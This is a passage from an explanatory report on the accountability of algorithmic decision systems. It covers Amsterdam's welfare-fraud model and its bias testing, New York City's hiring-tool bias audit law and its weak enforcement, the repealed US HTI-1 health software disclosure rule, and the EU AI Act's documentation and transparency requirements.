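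Chance is also a plausible explanation for the gap. Suppose the pilot had equal numbers of men and women, and the model wrongly flagged 100 people. A gap of 22% would mean 55 women and 45 men, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. With the same gap, chance would become an unlikely explanation only if the model had wrongly flagged about 400 people, a quarter of all the applicants. This may be why the city called its analysis inconclusive while the journalists reported that bias had returned. A longer pilot could have settled the question, but it would have subjected more people to needless investigations.

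### Objections to the purpose

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. In late 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council called for the project to end because it affected citizens' fundamental rights.

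Some of the council's objections concerned the design, and the city responded by removing age and reducing the number of features. But the council also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was "disproportionate". Lower error rates would not answer that argument. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. That may be true, but it does not address the objection that the data processing was disproportionate.

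Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also opposed the project. He warned that correcting for nationality might still leave women with a migration background worse off, and that adding more groups to the correction would only move the problem to smaller groups. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model might use much of the same data, but someone it wrongly flagged would probably get an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

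Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, gave the strongest reply when he pointed out that dropping Smart Check meant returning to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. This is a good argument against treating the old process as neutral, but equalling the caseworkers was not enough to justify spending an estimated €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system discriminated and added that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to concentrate on problems such as living costs rising faster than benefits.

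A better appeals process may not win over people in her position. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

### What openness made possible

When a journalist requested Amsterdam's records in January 2023, the city disclosed everything at once, including the code, the documentation and several versions of the model, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. But privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned the totals for each group.

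This let outsiders confirm the bias in the original model, compare measures the city had not chosen and discover the effect on parents. The reporters still had to trust the totals, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. The city also could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test sets, and some of its new figures differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain.

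The public received a much less informative report. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes the model's purpose, the kinds of data it used and the staff who checked its advice. It also claims that the model treated groups "more equally" than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It does not give the measure behind this claim, any error rates or the threshold. It also does not mention the reweighting, so readers would learn that nationality was not an input but not that the city had used it to adjust the model.

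The entry is also out of date. The city last changed it in September 2025, two years after the pilot, and it now lists the model as "out of use". But it still contains the claims about fairness and effectiveness from before the pilot and includes no results, so a resident could reasonably conclude that the city had retired a model that worked.

City councillors also learned of the project late. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said they first heard of it in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot. By then the city had chosen a definition of fairness, although IJmker saw questions such as what counts as bias or justified profiling as political. Openness about the code could not make up for the lack of an earlier public debate on these questions.

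### After the pilot

The city council accepted the decision to end the project in April 2024. The Participation Council no longer exists, because Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) repealed the rules that established it.

A draft letter to councillors, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, set out a plan to find out whether bias affects enforcement by adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion. The plan is promising because random checks reveal how common errors are in each group, including among people nobody suspects, which neither the caseworkers' choices nor the training data could show. The city had also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

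The dispute about purpose has continued nationally. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and urged public bodies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

Ending the use of such algorithms would not end unequal treatment. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis which found that the fraud unit of the UWV, the national benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had the analysis from December, but the public learned of it only when Dutch media reported it in October 2026. The social affairs minister, Hans Vijlbrief, asked for a thorough investigation.

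## New York City's hiring law: published bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested each tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. Amsterdam, by contrast, voluntarily tested its welfare model for bias and left the results out of its public register. New York began enforcing its law in July 2023 and was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial systems. But few employers have published an audit, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether the rest are breaking the law.

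### What employers must do

The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. It applies at every stage of screening, including the choice of whom to interview, but does not cover software that searches for people who have not yet applied. The employer is responsible for getting the audit, even if it bought the tool from a vendor.

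The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists what the summary must contain. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the employer gives the number of applicants, the share selected and an impact ratio (explained below). The employer also states where the data came from, how many applicants were of unknown sex or race, and when it began using the tool.

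At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use it, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on its careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

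The audit does not have to measure accuracy or validity, meaning whether people with high scores do the job better. It does not have to list the tool's features or target, although candidates can find out what type of data the employer collects. It also does not have to give results by age or disability. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) mentions a federal case, settled in 2023, about hiring software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit that met only New York's minimum requirements would not have tested for age discrimination.

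The law also doesn't require employers to act on the results. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law lets an employer keep using a tool whose audit suggests discrimination. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The impact ratio

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women. The rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 20/30, or 0.67, for women.

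US regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb minimum for the impact ratio, called the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory and deserves investigation, but does not prove discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum.

The impact ratio is practical because it requires only counts of applicants and selections. Employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed, so they cannot easily calculate the error rates that were central to the COMPAS dispute. But because the ratio ignores performance, it does not show whether the tool works. Software that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 for any large group, yet it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates. A low ratio could also reflect a real difference in relevant qualifications, which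 readers cannot check from the audit.

Combining sex and race can reveal gaps that don't appear in the separate figures, as Mitchell and colleagues argued for model cards, but it produces very small groups. In the department's example, with 2,571 applicants, the ratio for women is 0.98 and the lowest for any racial group is 0.84. The lowest for a combined group is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in that group, and if it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90.

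Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary still gives the group's size and selection rate. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

### Equal at the median, unequal at the top

Many tools score each applicant and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

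The department had first proposed dividing one group's average score by another's, but that ratio depends on the scale. If women averaged 40 points and men 50, the ratio would be 0.8, but adding 50 points to everyone's score would raise it to 0.9 without changing anyone's rank. Using the median as a cutoff avoids this problem, but it is rarely the cutoff employers use, because few interview half of their applicants.

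Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the employer interviews the 40 people with the highest scores.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 | |
| Above the median score | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 1.00 |
| In the top tenth, so interviewed | 30 (15%) | 10 (5%) | 0.33 |

The employer could truthfully publish a ratio of 1.00 while interviewing three times as many men as women. This can happen when men's scores are more spread out than women's, with more at both extremes. The published ratio is calculated at a threshold the employer does not use. The Epic sepsis model's AUROC had a similar limitation, because it did not measure performance at any particular threshold.

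Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic for this reason. They recommend measuring disparities across the range of scores, and suggest also requiring auditors to document the thresholds employers set. Some audits already report results at several thresholds, so measuring disparities beyond the median is workable.

### Pooled, invented and missing data

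Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, and all these low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex. A full audit contains 23 ratios, some for very small groups, so one low ratio is weak evidence against a tool. A high ratio is also weak evidence in the tool's favour, because there are problems with the underlying data.

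An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that the city's guidance does not clearly distinguish ratios for a whole dataset from ratios for each position.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
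|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 120 of 300 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Employer B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse than men at both employers but slightly better in the pooled data, because most women applied to the employer that selected more people. Either employer could publish the pooled result. Readers of real audits often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues think the audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably include results from the same analyses.

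When there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, and the department has set no requirements for that data. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would give ratios near 1 for large groups no matter how biased the real tool was.

The most common problem, found in 83% of the audits, was missing data on race or sex, which applicants often do not disclose. In several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 54 of 200 women (27%), for a ratio of 0.90, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the true rate for women would be 54 out of 300, or 18%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool instead selected all 100 women, men would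 have the lower rate, and the ratio would be 0.58.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that stated how many applicants had missing information. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of sex and race as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, which is still enough to make many reassuring results doubtful.

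The city does not let auditors use software to infer missing data on race or sex. But an auditor could report how often the tool selected people who did not answer, which would help narrow the range.

The rules also let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. An employer may exclude some periods from the data if the summary discloses this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software for these audits at their firm, Eticas, say in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that other cities should reconsider several matters before copying the law, including data requirements, data reliability and the impact ratio.

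### Why silence is hard to interpret

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as if they were looking for a job. The students covered 391 employers and spent up to half an hour on each. After checking the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audits and 13 notices. Eleven employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

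The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but Wright and colleagues argue that this does not establish how many were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover the way it uses one. It may also be hiding a bad result, or have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether the missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

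Many of those employers may have been right, because the department defined "substantially assist" narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The department's first draft also covered using the output to "modify" other conclusions, but the final rule does not.

Suppose two companies buy the same tool and give every applicant a score, an interview and a written test. The first weights the score at 40% and the interview and test at 30% each, so it must publish an audit. The second weights the score at 40%, the interview at 40% and the test at 20%. It doesn't have to publish an audit because the score does not outweigh the interview, even though the score has the same weight in both companies' decisions.

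The weights are internal, and a company that decides it is exempt does not have to tell anyone. It can therefore publish nothing, and outsiders may not know that a tool exists. This is a more basic failure than a vague model card, which at least shows that there is a model.

Wright and colleagues would instead have the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and require employers to file audits in a single public repository. A company that gives the score little weight could reasonably object to paying for a yearly audit, and the current definition gives employers a reason to rely less on software. But a short public declaration that a company uses a tool and considers itself exempt would cost very little and would let a regulator check the claim.

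### The case for the law, and employers' reasons not to publish

Even a flawed audit gives applicants a published figure for people like them, which Eric Loomis and the patients scored by the Epic model did not have. Readers don't need to know statistics to understand that a tool selected 30% of men and 20% of women. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* supports the law's aim of making employers account for how their systems treat the actual population of job seekers. Because the summaries include counts as well as ratios, researchers such as Gerchick and colleagues could look for errors and calculate the effect of missing data.

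The law may also change what employers do before they publish anything. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is that companies have to measure their tools' results and consider whether they need the tools at all. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

Few applicants are likely to benefit directly. The students often failed to find the documents after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on an employer's website, and the audits they did find rarely explained that a lower ratio means a larger disparity. An applicant who read one also had no comparable figure for human recruiters, so she might avoid a tool with a ratio of 0.75 and be judged by a recruiter with a lower ratio. Amsterdam, by contrast, had tested its caseworkers alongside its model.

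Employers object mainly to the risk of liability. A company that publishes a ratio below 0.8 gives federal regulators and rejected applicants evidence to use against it, and the law offers no protection in return. Its lawyers may reasonably advise that risking a fine is safer than publishing. In theory, one violation a day at the top rate could lead to fines of $547,500 a year, more than the $365,000 that the company in the age discrimination case paid to settle. But the fines will deter employers only if the city is likely to impose them.

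There is some evidence that employers withhold bad results. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many, possibly most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8. Nearly all of the 386 ratios in their sample were above that level. About half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues later collected had at least one low ratio, so companies do not hide every unfavourable figure. Still, the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

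### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To find out why, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, and tried to complain about hiring tools. The line misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits. Even if 311 had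 routed every call correctly, it would have helped only applicants who knew that a tool had scored them.

The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The department had made little use of its own investigation procedures or of the city's technology office, which had agreed to help with technical questions.

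All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The check could therefore find faults in published audits, but it could not find companies that had wrongly failed to publish one. If the law has a large compliance problem, it is probably among those companies.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. But it had mostly waited for complaints, which rarely reached it, so the lack of evidence does little to show that violations were uncommon. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised clearer instructions for complaints and closer checks of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't depend on complaints.

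### Enforcement and new laws in 2026

The department's approach may be changing under Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, who became its commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a note the law firm sent to clients in November, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The note names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

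The law's main duties appear to be unchanged. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) described the same yearly audit, published summary and notice to candidates. More active enforcement of the existing rules could improve the audits that employers publish, but the department would still have to investigate how a company weighs a score before it could show that the company was required to publish an audit.

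Some states have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants a tool's name and purpose, what personal data it analyses and where the data came from. The Connecticut law covers any tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so an employer could not avoid it merely by giving an interview equal weight. It does not require bias audits, but courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test their tools but not to show applicants the results.

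## Two laws on what a report must contain: the US health software rule and the EU AI Act

New York's law requires employers to publish one kind of test result, while two other laws list what a developer must disclose about a whole system. Since January 2025, a US rule called HTI-1 has required companies that sell hospital record software to describe their predictive tools. The agency that wrote the rule has repealed this requirement, effective December 28, 2026. The European Union's AI Act sets longer lists for high-risk systems in areas such as health care, hiring, welfare and policing, but the EU has postponed those requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. Neither law's disclosure requirements will therefore be in force for most of 2027.

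### Which tools the US rule covered

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs the federal certification programme for electronic record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a 2021 survey cited by ONC (2025), 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had a certified system. ONC could therefore reach almost every US hospital by making disclosure a condition of certification.

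HTI-1 covered "predictive decision support interventions". Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, defines these as technology that derives relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The Epic sepsis score fits this definition, but a checklist that doctors wrote from a clinical guideline does not, because it was not trained on data.

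Developers did not have to offer predictive tools, and they were responsible only for those they supplied as part of their certified software. They were not responsible for another company's tool, even if staff saw its output through the record system, according to Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024). A nurse might therefore see two risk scores on one screen, with the required information available for only one of them.

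### The 31 source attributes

The rule called each required item a "source attribute". The table groups the 31 items by what they disclose and shows how many the developer could mark as unavailable.

| What the items disclose | Items | Could be marked unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funder, and what the output is | 4 | 0 |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | 4 | 0 |
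| Uses to avoid, known risks and limits | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and certain inputs | 4 | 0 |
| Steps taken to make the output fair and reduce bias | 2 | 0 |
| How and where someone tested the tool on outside data | 4 | 4 |
| Results for validity and fairness, and any studies of patient outcomes | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring after installation, including results on local data | 4 | 2 |
| Schedule for updates and corrections | 2 | 2 |

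The regulation, published in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), required plain-language descriptions that "a limited set of identified users" could open. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary from the health technology association HIMSS, the software could show them on screen, behind a further click or through a link. Developers had until December 31, 2024 to prepare them.

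Patients had no right to see this information. The public got only a summary of how each developer managed the risks of its tools, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* explains. Developers had objected that disclosure would expose trade secrets, but the agency replied that it saw no new risk to proprietary information. The agency seems right, since none of the 31 items is a formula or a set of weights.

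The list was better than the standard model card in some ways. The developer had to state whether the tool was meant to inform a clinician's decision or replace it, which matters to a nurse who disagrees with an alert. The developer also had to say when information was missing. A hospital that saw "not available" beside external validation would know to run its own test before switching on the alerts. If a model card left that section out, the hospital couldn't tell whether the validation had been done.

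But the 11 items that developers could mark as unavailable included everything about outside testing. A developer that had tested a tool only on records from the hospitals that supplied its training data could therefore comply fully. The sepsis and pneumonia cases show that such a test may reveal little about how a tool performs at other hospitals.

The rule also required little disclosure of a model's features. At a minimum, a developer had to say whether the model used any of nine kinds of information: race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and health status assessments. This would help a hospital check for discrimination, but a buyer would not have learned from it that the first Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders, the input that most needed explaining.

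The rule named no performance measure and did not require developers to report a decision threshold or how the training records defined the outcome. A developer could report validity as a single AUROC, and the developer of a model that predicted cost could describe its output as a risk score without discussing whether cost was a good proxy for illness.

### Why the agency repealed the duty

The agency proposed removing the disclosures in December 2025, less than a year after they became compulsory. The proposal, called HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven, according to Healthcare Dive. The final rule, published on October 28, 2026, still removes the disclosures. It removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Developers also no longer have to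 manage the risks of their predictive tools or keep that work up to date, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, lists three reasons the agency gave for the repeal: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Comments from the American College of Radiology (ACR) describe the proposal as partly a way to comply with an executive order on removing barriers to AI.

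#### Little use by clinicians

The first reason is plausible, since a nurse with a patient to assess will not stop to read about training data. But if a document's main purpose is to inform a purchase, the number of clinicians who open it is a poor measure of its value. Suppose three members of a hospital's AI committee read a tool's disclosures, decide that the developer tested it on the wrong patients, and reject it. The disclosures have then affected the care of every patient the tool would have scored, even if none of the hospital's 2,000 nurses ever opens them.

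According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on the proposal opposed the removal, and some replied that the real readers were the hospital staff responsible for governance, procurement and safety. The regulation's wording supports this view, because it required access only for a limited set of users. However, ONC's web page on the original rule, *HTI-1 Final Rule*, says the aim was to let "clinical users" judge whether the algorithms behind their decisions were fair, valid and safe. Low use by clinicians does count as a failure by that standard.

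The claim that the disclosures were not useful is harder to judge. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, but after less than a year, there may not have been time to demonstrate it. Hospitals that installed their tools before 2025 had chosen them without the disclosures, so the first useful evidence would have come from later purchases and renewals.

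There is little published research on how complete the disclosures were or how hospitals used them. Studies from before HTI-1, when developers decided for themselves what to tell customers, suggest why hospitals might have needed the disclosures. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) compared Epic's documents for 12 models with 15 reporting guidelines and found that a typical document covered about two-fifths of the items that applied to it.

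Many hospitals also had no test results of their own. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a national survey from 2023. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their record software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on local data and only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have done these tests. For hospitals that had not, the developer's account may have been the main evidence available. This suggests that the hospitals with most to gain from the disclosures were not those with the best-staffed AI committees, though it does not show that staff read the disclosures after 2025.

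#### Cost

The agency estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. Pennic explains that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%. The estimate covers all 21 criteria that the agency removed or revised, so it does not show what the disclosures alone cost.

It also counts savings to developers, but some of the work will move to their customers. A developer can write one account of a tool and share it with every hospital that uses the tool. Without that account, each hospital has to request the information, negotiate for it or test the tool itself. For example, the organisations using Epic's revised sepsis model would all have much the same questions.

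ONC could reply that developers will keep providing what customers value, but this argument is weaker for disclosures than for software functions. ONC made the argument in its proposal about another criterion, the list of a patient's implanted devices, writing that removing a function customers wanted would be costly for developers. A screen that lists implants keeps working if the developer leaves it alone, but a page of performance results becomes misleading if the developer retrains the model and doesn't update the page.

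#### Other regulators

The third reason assumes that other rules cover the same matters. The FDA regulates some predictive software as medical devices, but Nonalgorithmic notes that it does not review many tools built into record systems. Federal law exempts certain decision-support software if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. It seems odd to rely on the FDA while removing information that would have made it easier for health professionals to do that review.

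The anti-discrimination rule, which the department issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act, applies to hospitals and others that provide care, not to the companies that sell them software. It requires these providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. HTI-1 required developers to disclose most of those inputs. Once that requirement ends, providers will still have to look for this information, but they will have no guaranteed source for it.

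#### Responses to the repeal

In a letter to the agency, California Attorney General Rob Bonta objected specifically to losing the requirement (California Attorney General, 2026). He called it "one of the most significant guardrails" on health care AI at the federal level, according to HealthLeaders. AMIA, an association of medical informatics specialists, supported the aim of reducing burdens but cautioned against removing criteria on privacy, security and AI transparency (*ASTP/ONC HTI-5 Proposed Rule*, 2026). WEDI, an industry group that works on health data exchange, also opposed the change. It asked the agency to monitor record systems after the repeal and restore any criterion that proved critical, according to TechTarget. In the final rule, the agency kept basic privacy and security requirements but not the disclosures.

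Companies that make electronic health record software were more positive. EHR Association (2026), a statement from their trade body, welcomed several of the changes on the day the agency released the rule, but did not mention the disclosures.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital with one supplier and no data scientists has much less bargaining power and is less able to check the information the supplier provides.

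The commentary also recommends that hospitals record how often staff override a tool, and gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the total to 84%, so clinicians approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). Monitoring complements disclosure because it provides figures like this one, which no document written before the pilot could have contained. However, it works only if the hospital already knows what the tool was supposed to do.

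### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, treats two kinds of system as high-risk. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including emergency patient triage, recruitment, decisions about welfare benefits, remote biometric identification and police assessments of the risk of reoffending. The second is AI in products that need outside approval under EU safety law, which in the original Act included many medical devices. Most of the systems in the earlier cases would probably have counted as high-risk if they had been used the same way in the EU under these rules.

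#### Article 13: instructions for the deployer

Article 13 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- its expected accuracy, the measures used, and the circumstances that could affect it
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including from misuse
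- how to interpret the output, and how people should oversee the system
- maintenance, updates and the expected lifetime of the system

The instructions must also, "when appropriate", describe performance for particular groups and give either the specifications for input data or other relevant facts about the training and test data. For a system that scores people, a cautious developer would read "when appropriate" broadly, but another could decide that results by ethnic group were not appropriate because it had never collected the data. HTI-1 was stricter on this point, since it required the developer to give fairness results from its own test data whether or not it thought them relevant.

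The duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy could be valuable. A developer that knew its sepsis alerts often came after doctors had ordered antibiotics would have had to consider telling the hospital, and a seller of face search software would have had to mention blurred photographs. But the duty covers only known or foreseeable circumstances, so developers who test carelessly have less to disclose than those who test carefully.

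#### Annex IV: a technical file for the authorities

Annex IV describes a much longer file that the developer must complete before selling the system and then keep up to date. The file covers the design, the data, the tests and the plan for monitoring the system in use. Several of these items were missing in the earlier cases.

The developer must state what the system is designed to optimise for and how the training data was labelled. For the care-management score, an accurate report would have said that the system was designed to predict future spending and that its labels came from insurance claims. An official who compared this with the intended purpose, finding patients in need, could have asked whether spending was a good measure of need.

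The file must also describe the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs the developer made to meet the Act's requirements. Amsterdam's decision to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged would belong here, as would the reweighting and its effect on other measures. The developer must explain why the performance measures suit the system, report the system's accuracy for the groups on which it is meant to be used, and include dated test reports signed by the people responsible.

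This is the fullest report required by any law or standard in the earlier cases, but it may have few readers. The developer keeps the file for ten years and gives it to authorities that ask for it. For most of the listed uses, including triage, the developer checks its own compliance, so no official or outside assessor has to read the file before the system goes on sale. A deployer has no general right to see it. The file contains design details that a competitor could use, which may be a good reason to keep it confidential, but this leaves the explanation of a threshold or a fairness choice with the authorities, who are the least likely to read it.

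The file should still affect what developers do. An employee who has to sign a test report may insist on a proper test, just as New York's audits led at least one company to reconsider its hiring tools. After an accident or complaint, an authority could also consult the file, rather than rely on anyone's memory, to see what the developer knew when it sold the system.

#### What the public and affected people receive

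For most of the listed uses, the developer must register the system in a public EU database. The entry includes the system's intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, and the instructions for use. A journalist or patient group could therefore read the same instructions as the hospital, which is much more than Amsterdam's register entry offered. The database leaves out the instructions for biometric, policing and migration systems, so a dispute like the British one over the match threshold could still happen in the EU.

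As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires developers to register systems that are on the list of sensitive uses but that they consider exempt because they pose little risk. New York's law has no such requirement for employers.

Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess how a listed system could affect people's rights before they use it. Public authorities must publish a summary of the findings in the database.

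A person affected by a decision gets less detail. The deployer must tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation might have helped Eric Loomis, but it need not include the weight of each answer or the error rates.

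### The delay and the missing standards

An EU amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and of those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

One reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without defining it, so developers need more detail to know which tests will satisfy an authority. European standards are supposed to supply that detail. A developer that follows an approved standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement.

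In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. That October they adopted faster procedures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment the same month, while standards on matters such as accuracy and bias were at an earlier stage. The Commission had originally proposed that the high-risk duties start once the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Fixed dates are easier for hospitals and employers to plan for, but they may leave developers little time to apply the finished standards before the duties start.

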